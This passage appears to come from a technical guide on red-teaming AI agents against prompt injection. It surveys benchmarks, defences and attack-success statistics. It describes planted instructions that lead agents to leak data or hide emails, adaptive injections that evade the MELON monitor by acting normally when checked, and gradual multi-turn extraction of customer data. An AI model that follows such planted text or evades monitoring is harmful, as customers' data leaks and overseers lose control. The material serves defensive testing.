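| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting puts marks around text to separate trusted from untrusted material, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. PIGuard is a filter trained to recognise injections. In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed template scored zero even with no defence, so a developer who added any of these defences and reran the fixed test would have seen a perfect result that the defence did not cause.

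The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call because it probably came from the document and not from the user. With Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON. When the search was given a description of MELON, it adapted by finding injections that told the agent to behave normally when it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

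Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, reasoning that a defence isn't secure if a day's work on rented hardware can break it. Few real attackers might go to that effort. But when the guided search succeeded on AgentDojo, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, which is few enough for a patient customer to submit as tickets by hand.

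The results are less useful for ranking the defences, since the tests used different benchmarks and the AgentDojo part covered only 80 cases. The tests also left out systems that plan their tool calls before reading any untrusted text. That design would block most of the selected attacks, but it suits only a limited range of tasks.

### Measuring the gap

He et al. (2026) measured the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks more systematically, using seven existing defences and six adaptive attacks. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap was 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and averaged 15.8 points across the two models.

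The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40, selected because a simple attack had already succeeded on them when the model had no defence. Some of the gap in results may therefore come from the adaptive attacks having easier targets.

A fairer comparison sets each defence against the undefended model on the same cases. Averaged over the fixed attacks, the PIGuard filter cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.3%. Averaged over the adaptive attacks, it gave no benefit, as the rate was 32.1% without the filter and 33.8% with it. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, kept part of its benefit under adaptive attacks, lowering the success rate to 12.5%.

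The defence that He and colleagues developed themselves did better still. It trains the agent to check, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request. The training attacks come from a model rewarded for finding new strategies. On Qwen3-4B, the adaptive attacks succeeded against this defence 2.9% of the time on average, and the best of them succeeded in three of the 40 cases. So defences can differ in how well they do under adaptive testing. However, the guided search had 200 queries per case, compared with 800 in the earlier study, and no human testers took part. The smaller query budget may not matter much, since Nasr and colleagues saw their search level off after 100 to 200 queries, and the absence of human testers probably matters more.

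### When a fixed set is enough

He and colleagues used only 40 cases because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. A fixed set is repeatable and cheap enough to run after every change to the support agent's prompt. If three of 400 stored tickets succeeded last week and 40 succeed today, the agent has almost certainly got worse, and the developer can see which tickets now get through. An adaptive search generates new tickets each time and its results vary considerably between runs, so a similar rise might be due to chance.

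Some attackers can't adapt. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV usually gets one attempt and never learns how the employer's screening program handled it. A good fixed set of test inputs may be closer to the real threat to that program than a search with 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are worth having against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

However, it is easy to misjudge whether a system meets this condition. If the screening program is a commercial product, the applicant can buy a copy and practise on it, as the tester practised on the surrogate horse model. The support agent clearly doesn't meet it, since anyone can open a ticket, read the reply and try again. The retailer should run the fixed set for every release and an adaptive search less often, especially after changing the model or a defence.

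### When the search finds nothing

An adaptive search can fail because the defence is strong or because the search is poor, and the success rate is zero in both cases. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, encountered this problem with a defence that trains an agent to respond to a document containing an injection as it would to the clean document. With Gemma-4-12B, the defence reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks.

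Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, an adaptive attack based on reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero. PISmith learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it has nothing to learn from when all of them score zero. The researchers therefore limited their claims to fixed attacks, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", rather than reporting a 0% success rate under adaptive attack.

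In other tests, by He et al., PISmith succeeded in 25% of cases on Qwen3-4B without a defence. A tester whose search repeatedly finds no successful attacks should therefore run the same search on the agent with its defence switched off. If the search succeeds only with the defence off, that is some evidence that the defence works, though a better or longer search might still get through. If it fails both times, the tester needs a scorer that gives partial credit, a stronger starting set of attacks, or some human testers before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

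## Testing agents and retrieval systems

An agent's final reply can look normal after an attack has succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does both and then summarises the rest of the inbox, so a tester who grades only the summary misses the attack.

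Testing single replies also skips the steps that bring hostile text to the agent. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the injection's position in a sequence of tool calls, its wording and the number of turns the agent had, and found that position mattered most. Cleaning only the first tool result would have caught 67% of the successful injections, and the rest got in later. Claude Haiku never followed an injection, partly because it resisted them and partly because it made few tool calls. Testers need to tell these two reasons apart, because an agent that avoided an injection only by not opening a hostile document may open that document in another run.

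### Where hostile text gets in

| Entry point | How an attacker could reach the support agent |
|---|---|
| User message | A customer types the instruction into the chat |
| Retrieved document | An old ticket or an edited manual turns up in a search |
| Tool result | A parcel-tracking service returns a delivery note that a stranger wrote |
| Tool description | The supplier of a tool hides an instruction in its documentation |
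| Memory | The agent saves a note during one conversation and reads it in another |
| Another agent | A translation agent passes on an instruction from the text it translated |

Agents commonly learn what their tools do from documentation in their prompt. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, puts the documentation of every available tool there. A hostile description is easy to overlook and can influence an agent that never calls the tool, so testers also need to audit the servers that supply tools.

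Allahbakhsh and colleagues compare a hijacked agent to a "confused deputy", an older security term for a privileged program tricked into misusing its authority. The support agent is allowed to read past cases and send email, so an attacker who has neither permission can do both by persuading the agent. OWASP asks testers to list every entry point before they start and to report any they leave untested as a finding.

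### Following one instruction through the system

Suppose the retailer's tester writes a ticket about a leaking coffee machine. In it, the tester asks whoever handles similar cases to email the code KESTREL-4471 to an outside address that the tester controls. The code is a worthless canary, but a real attacker would ask for a customer's file in the same way.

The tester submits the ticket through the public form, closes the case and waits for the nightly job that adds closed cases to the agent's search collection. Then the tester looks for the code in the search index. If the code is missing, a filter may have removed it, or the program that reads tickets may have dropped part of the text by accident.

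Next, 50 invented customers report similar leaks. For each one, the trace shows whether the search returned the old ticket, whether the agent then tried to email the code, and whether the permission check let the message out. The counts might be:

| Stage | Evidence | Count | Fault if the text gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket enters the collection | The code is in the index | 1 of 1 | The retailer files strangers' text without removing instructions |
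| The search returns it | The passage is in the trace | 30 of 50 | The search offers customers' text as reference material |
| The agent follows it | The agent calls the email tool with the code | 6 of 30 | The model treats data as an instruction |
| The call goes through | The test mail server holds the message | 0 of 6 | The rule on recipients is missing or too loose |

A tester who counted only leaked messages would report 0 out of 50. Counting each stage separately shows that the agent obeyed the instruction in 20% of the cases where it saw it, and that a single check prevented every leak. If the retailer improves its search so that the old ticket always comes up, the agent will attempt about ten leaks in 50 cases instead of six. If someone then relaxes the rule on recipients, some of those emails will go out.

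OWASP also recommends planting instructions in documents that should rank low for the query, because modern search systems reorder their results and can bring up unexpected passages.

### Sending calls straight to the permission check

The tester learns little about the permission check from six refused emails, so they should also send it forged calls without involving the model, as described earlier. They should vary the arguments as well as the tool. For the email tool, they might put the outsider in the copy field, use an address one letter different from the customer's, or attach a file from another case. Some calls should be legitimate, to confirm that the check doesn't refuse everything.

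The arguments matter because an attacker often needs only the tools the task already requires. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the model chooses its tools before it reads any untrusted text. It cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%, but it doesn't help when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests this weakness with 90 cases in which the injected text tampers with a decision inside the user's own task. A defence based on tool policy barely reduced the attack success rate, from 17.0% to 15.4%, because most of the attacks used the expected tools and changed only the values. The support agent needs its email tool for every ticket, so a useful check has to compare the recipient with the customer on the case.

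### Conversations over many turns

OWASP advises running single-turn and many-turn tests separately, because a limit that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. A caller who wants another customer's address might begin by asking about the returns policy for gifts, then mention a particular gift, ask whether it arrived, and finally ask where it was delivered. No single message looks like an attack, so the judge needs the whole trace, and the report should give the turn on which the agent failed.

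An attack can also be delayed. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an injection that instructs the agent to do nothing until the user gives it a task with the tools the attack needs. Their 2024 benchmark could not test this because each case contained only one task. To test the support agent's memory, the harness has to plant the instruction in one customer's session and look for its effect in another's. It must keep the agent's memory between the two sessions and clear it only after the second, because the usual reset would remove the attack.

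Ordinary failures also occur in long sessions. OWASP suggests testing for these by filling the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and making tools return errors halfway through a task. Where a person must approve risky actions, testers can also check whether a stream of urgent requests wears them down.

### Whose records the search returns

A retrieval system can leak data without any injection. To test for this, the tester creates two fictional customers, Ana and Ben, each with one case containing a different canary. The tester then queries the search index directly with Ana's credentials. If the search returns Ben's canary, the system fails the test, even if the language model would not have repeated it. OWASP counts the data as outside its permitted boundary once the search returns it.

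This test doesn't use a model, so the results should be repeatable, and a program can check many combinations of users and documents against the permissions in the original database. One likely fault is a search tool that uses a single account with access to everything, so it can't distinguish Ana's requests from Ben's. Another is a stale copy, so after the retailer deletes Ben's case or restricts access to it, the tester should confirm that the text is also gone from the index and any cache.

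Tests should also cover the labels on documents. If a customer can make a ticket appear to come from the legal department, the search may rank it higher or the agent may give it more weight.

### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases. The benchmark has three main scores:

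- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that refuses everything scores zero on all three measures. Debenedetti and colleagues used code to check the state of the simulated accounts before and after each run. They avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that could hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

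In 2024, every model completed fewer than 66% of the tasks, even without attacks. A generic injection that addressed the user and the model by name succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases, and getting either name wrong roughly halved that rate. In the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of the text, attacks succeeded 92% of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to distinguish agents that resist the attack from those that can't do the task.

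The fixed attacks soon lost their value as a measure of safety. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Against the later GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's fixed template had a success rate of zero even without a defence, as the earlier comparison of defences showed.

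Newer benchmarks are harder. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test guards, has longer tasks and includes helpful third-party instructions, so an agent can't stay safe by ignoring every instruction it reads. On *INFUSE* (2026), a judging model rated 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

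### AgentRedBench

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) covers a wider range of business software, with mock versions of 24 services including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. The mocks offer the same tools as the real services, and the attacker controls only some of the content in them.

Most of the 215 scenarios exploit something the user left unspecified. In one, the user asks the agent to update the notes on a customer account and email a summary to the account's owner. According to a line planted in the notes, summaries now go to a compliance address, and the agent sends the summary there. Other attacks insert text into a message that goes to the right person, or get the agent to include a hostile link in its summary. When an attack required something the user had explicitly ruled out, with an instruction such as "update only the description", every model followed the user's instruction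 in 98% to 100% of cases.

For each scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes hostile text to suit the service and the user's request. The harness plants the text and runs the target agent, and Haiku then judges the trace. If the attack fails, Haiku uses the judge's explanation to rewrite the text and try again, for up to five attempts in total. In a separate comparison on 96 scenarios, one attempt succeeded in 55.2% of cases, three attempts with the same text in 68.8%, and three attempts with rewriting in 77.1%. The 8.3-point gain from rewriting over repeating the same text may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to +21).

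Without a guard, the attacks fully or partially succeeded in 32.1% of scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Success rates ranged from 63.7% to 72.6% on three GPT-5.4 models and from 78.6% to 81.4% on three Gemini models.

These rates are too high as estimates for ordinary office work, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded during development. They call the rates upper bounds and rely on the ranking of the models instead. But the selection also affects the ranking, since it probably raises Haiku's rate more than the other models' rates. Dingeto and Leeney attribute the 47-point gap between Sonnet and Haiku mainly to alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, but some of the gap may come from how they chose the scenarios.

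They also trained a guard, AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that reads each tool result before the agent does and blocks suspicious ones. On four services that it had not seen in training, it caught 132 of 133 injected results and flagged none of 110 harmless ones. The best of four existing open guards caught 13 of the 133 and wrongly flagged 15 of the 110, though none of the four had been built for tool results. Dingeto and Leeney then took scenarios where attacks had succeeded and replayed the attacks with and without their guard:

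| Target | Success without guard | Success with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9% | 10.9% |

The guard also caught 85.5% and 90.0% of the injected results when two models outside its training data wrote the attacks. In 50 further scenarios, text in one service triggers an action in another. Attacks on an unguarded Haiku succeeded in 68.0% of these scenarios, and the guard caught 88.2% of the injected results.

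However, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the guard. AgentRedGuard relies on recurring surface features, such as fake audit notices and official-sounding web domains, and an attacker who noticed this could write attacks without them. The PIGuard filter described earlier lost all its benefit on one model once attacks adapted, so AgentRedGuard needs testing against adaptive attacks before the retailer relies on it. Dingeto and Leeney both work for the company StackOne. The benchmark's maintainers keep the scenarios private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can submit a system for testing but can't examine the attacks.

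### Recent results and the attempts they allow

The largest recent set of human attacks comes from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. For most attacks, success meant causing the harmful action and leaving no sign of it in the reply. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants could keep trying, and every model failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was much less common. A tester building a fixed set should therefore prefer attacks that have beaten strong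 models.

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. It also trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, gives results for both. The table lists these results beside CAISI's earlier figures for five attacker goals.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
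|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1; 25 | 57%; 80% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1; 10; 15 | 0.1%; 0.7%; 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 1; 10; 15 | 0.4%; 3.6%; 4.8% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best non-Claude model | 15 | 9.2% |
| Shade, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 31 of 40 scenarios; 18 with extra detectors |
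| Shade, September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 200 per scenario | 7 of 40 scenarios; 5 with extra detectors |

In most of Shade's coding scenarios, at least one attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded, whereas on the Gray Swan benchmark only 0.3% of attacks on coding tasks succeeded within 15 attempts. The difference is partly due to the number of attempts and to Shade's training on the same scenarios it was tested on. Sonnet 5 resisted Shade far better under the same conditions, which a buyer would not expect from the newer Fable 5.1's low benchmark rates alone.

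Benchmark scores also depend on which attacks are included. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 0% in 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September figure for the same model and number of attempts was 4.8%, but the test then had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the model became weaker.

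### From simulated services to real ones

Simulated services work well for measuring an agent's decisions. *NetInjectBench* (2026), for example, records which network-management tool an agent calls and with what arguments, without changing any real equipment. But a forbidden call in such a test doesn't show that the attack would have worked, since a real device or a permission check might have blocked it.

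Attackers in these tests also tend to have unusual advantages. In the Gray Swan competition, they saw the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as a measure of how often real attacks happen. Anthropic makes a similar point about Shade's 200 attempts, noting that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every try.

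Other differences make real systems more dangerous. The competition gave the agent only one turn, so it left out delayed attacks and gradual persuasion. Anthropic also notes that a real attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, which at a success rate of 0.1% would hijack one agent on average. The simulations can also contain mistakes, and CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them.

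This type of failure also occurs outside the laboratory. Dingeto and Leeney cite a 2025 disclosure by the security firm Aim Labs, in which a malicious email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Neither AgentDojo nor AgentRedBench compares its success rates with those in production, so the benchmark rates may not hold there. A retailer can reasonably use such benchmarks to choose between two models tested under the same conditions. But to decide whether the chosen model may send email unsupervised, the retailer needs the staged test on a copy of its own system.

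## Estimating attack success and interpreting a clean result

In the staged test of the support agent, the permission check stopped all six emails to the outside address. However, a check that lets through one in three such emails would still stop six in a row about 9% of the time. The retailer can't rely on a count like this until it knows what the count measures and how easily it could have happened by chance.

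### One attempt and many attempts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves. ASR@1 allows one attempt at each goal. ASR@N allows N attempts and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a definition equivalent to

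$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,N})\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of goals, and $s_{i,j}$ is 1 if attempt $j$ at goal $i$ succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many repetitions of the whole test.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time. It has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

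ASR@1 alone doesn't determine ASR@N. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of failing per attempt on each of 100 goals, while another always fails on one goal and never on the other 99. Both have an ASR@1 of 1%. With 392 attempts per goal, the first agent's ASR is about 98% and the second's is still 1%.

The retailer needs ASR@1 to estimate the risk from an attacker who sends the same hostile email to thousands of companies, since each company's agent reads it once. It needs ASR@N for a customer who can keep opening tickets until one works.

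### Comparing two success rates

A difference in N can make one attack look far better than another. The jailbreak method Generation Exploitation tries many settings for how randomly a model chooses its words. In the paper that introduced it, its ASR on Llama 2 13B Chat was 89%, against 31% for GCG, a gradient search that adds a string of characters to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation was allowed 392 replies per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and was scored on the most promising one, while GCG was allowed a single reply.

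They then collected 49 replies to each request at every setting. About 20% of replies were harmful at most settings, and more randomness had little effect on that rate. But more randomness did raise the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply in 49, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

Repeating a request unchanged can therefore work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with high randomness, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts per request. The best method reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack should at least succeed more often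 than repetition.

The goals also have to be real harms. Some of the 160 requests ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps, and answering them would not break any reasonable policy. Judge errors can also distort a comparison. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. The measured ASR is still 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

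Even a single attack on a single model can produce quite different ASRs. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured four jailbreak attacks while varying the random seed, the judge's settings and the number of consecutive harmful verdicts required for a success. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness, so the judge's inconsistency had caused it. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack had an ASR of 86% with a deterministic judge and 32% with a highly random one.

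Changing only the random seed shifted most of the results by up to 20 percentage points. The evaluation used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict shifted a result by ten points. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, which suggests that rankings are more reliable than absolute rates when the number of attempts is equal.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

An attacker with a script can easily make 1,000 attempts at a goal, but a tester with hundreds of goals may not be able to make that many for each one. Feng and colleagues developed SABER, a method that predicts ASR@N from fewer attempts.

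SABER gives each goal its own probability θ that a single attempt succeeds, and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α+β), which is the ASR@1. A goal survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the distribution gives the share of goals that the attacker still hasn't achieved, and for large N the result is approximately

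$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions; for example, Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The exponent contains only α because, after many attempts, the surviving goals are mostly those with θ close to zero, and α controls how common those are.

If α = 0.4 and β = 4, the ASR@1 is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. Γ(4.4) is about 10.14, so the fraction in the formula is 10.14/6 = 1.69. For N = 100, N^(−α) is 0.158, and the predicted ASR is 1 − 1.69 × 0.158, or 73%. The exact calculation, without the large-N approximation, gives 74%. For N = 1,000, the prediction is 89%. The approximation is useless for a single attempt, where it gives −69%.

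If every goal had the same 9% chance of being achieved per attempt, 100 attempts at each would achieve practically all of them. The real curve flattens because the easy goals are achieved first. With α = 0.4, about 40% of the goals still unachieved after a given number of attempts remain unachieved after ten times as many.

That regularity allows a shortcut. A tester who has measured the ASR at n attempts and estimated α can predict the rest with

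$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues tested the shortcut on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each of the 12 combinations to establish the true rates, then gave SABER only 100 attempts per request. Its predictions of ASR@1000 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate. The simpler method treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as permanently safe, but later attempts succeeded on many such requests. In one combination, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

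The experiment also shows that the better attack can depend on N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained model that writes adversarial endings did better on the first attempt than random changes to letters and capitals. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 attempts their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

SABER has several limits. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. It also implies that an attacker will eventually achieve every goal, which is wrong if the retailer's permission check reliably blocks every outside address. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes a share of impossible goals, but after 100 failed attempts a tester can't tell an impossible goal from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. SABER also treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't describe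 an attacker who learns from each reply. Its remaining errors were mostly underestimates of attack success, which are more dangerous in a security test than overestimates.

A tester with a limited budget should usually try more goals rather than make more attempts at each one. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

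### When no attack succeeds

A tester who sees no successful attacks has no curve to extrapolate. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, a tester who runs 100 trials misses the problem 37% of the time, and needs 299 trials to reduce that to 5%. When p is 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. This is roughly 3/n when n is large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the jailbreak benchmark AdvBench, gives a bound of 0.57%, or one failure in 174. For the six blocked emails the bound is 39%. A permission check with a higher failure rate than that would have blocked all six less than 5% of the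 time.

A developer can publish the bound using only the counts it already has. Yet in nine published safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### How much a result should change the tester's mind

Kaur also asks how strongly a result should count for or against a system. Suppose the retailer's developers have made a change that they hope has halved the agent's failure rate. Either the rate is still $p_u$, or it is now half that, $p_s$. A clean result in n trials has a likelihood ratio of

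$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the change didn't work, divided by its probability if it did. Multiplying the earlier odds that the change didn't work by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

With 520 trials and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result has a ratio of 0.77, so a tester who began with a 50% belief that the change had failed should lower it only to 44%. A single failure in those trials has a ratio of 1.54 and would raise the belief to 61%. The table gives the figures for other rates.

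| Failure rates compared | Belief in the higher rate after no failures in 520 | After one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2% or 0.1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

For common failures, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. The two are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.133%, and for rarer failures the observed failure is stronger. The rate at which they are equal is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so with 100,000 trials it is about 0.0007%.

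In the first row, one failure makes the agent look safer. The tester would expect about five failures in 520 trials at a failure rate of 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. With 520 trials, a single failure favours the lower rate whenever the higher rate is above about 0.267%.

This reasoning only concerns which of two rates is right. If the question is whether the agent can leak a customer's file at all, a reproducible leak shows that it can, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't. The retailer should fix a reproducible leak even if the overall count suggests that the agent has improved.

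Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. For a benchmark, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean result on every trial the budget allows. Suppose the budget allows 100,000 trials, and the tester wants to know whether a system fails at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about one in 72,000, even a clean result can't halve the odds in its favour. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

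The amount of evidence needed depends on how much a wrong decision would cost. If a bad release would cost the retailer 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the clean result has to shift them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials at a failure rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

A fixed set of prompts is an inefficient way to collect evidence about rare failures. A skilled attack can be much more efficient if it succeeds often against unsafe systems and rarely against safe ones.

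Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break the support agent, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because that result is nine times as likely for a safe agent as for an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of breaking an unsafe agent and a 0.05% chance of breaking a safe one.

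Suppose another campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of safe ones. Five independent failures of this campaign shift the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than one failure of the first. If it broke 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence either way. An attack that gets almost any agent to reveal its instructions might be like this, since agents that protect customers' files well may still reveal their instructions. The retailer could not learn whether the files are safe from the attack's high success rate, however impressive it looked in a report.

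A tester has to estimate both rates to use this argument with real numbers. Estimating the first requires a system with a known weakness, such as the support agent with its rule on recipients switched off. Estimating the second is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories often build deliberately weak reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect these models.

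### Trials that depend on each other

All these calculations assume independent trials, but the trials in a test set are seldom independent. Suppose the retailer's 500 hostile tickets are 20 tickets, each worded 25 ways. If the agent resists one wording of a ticket, it will probably resist the others, so the extra wordings add less information than new tickets would.

Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 500 tickets therefore provide about as much information as 147 independent ones, far fewer than the 299 needed for a failure rate of 1%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends calculating the final bound with a model that includes the grouping.

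The tester must also choose the right unit to count. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts and reported that four produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But the model answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic didn't publish the number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response. Users would want to know that rate, because they receive individual responses. In an adaptive attack, each attempt builds on the last, so the unit is the whole campaign, and an expert who sends 100 tickets while learning from every reply has run one trial.

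Independent test prompts can still be unrepresentative. Kaur compared the prompts in two jailbreak benchmarks with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send. Still, a clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs like those tested.

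### Attackers that vary between runs

An automated attacker can miss a weakness in one attempt that it would find in another. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models attack the same server 100 times each. The server had three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection, a weak login password, and a file service that let anyone read confidential files. The instructions and the control program stayed the same throughout.

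| Attacking model | Runs that exploited all three weaknesses, out of 100 |
|---|---|
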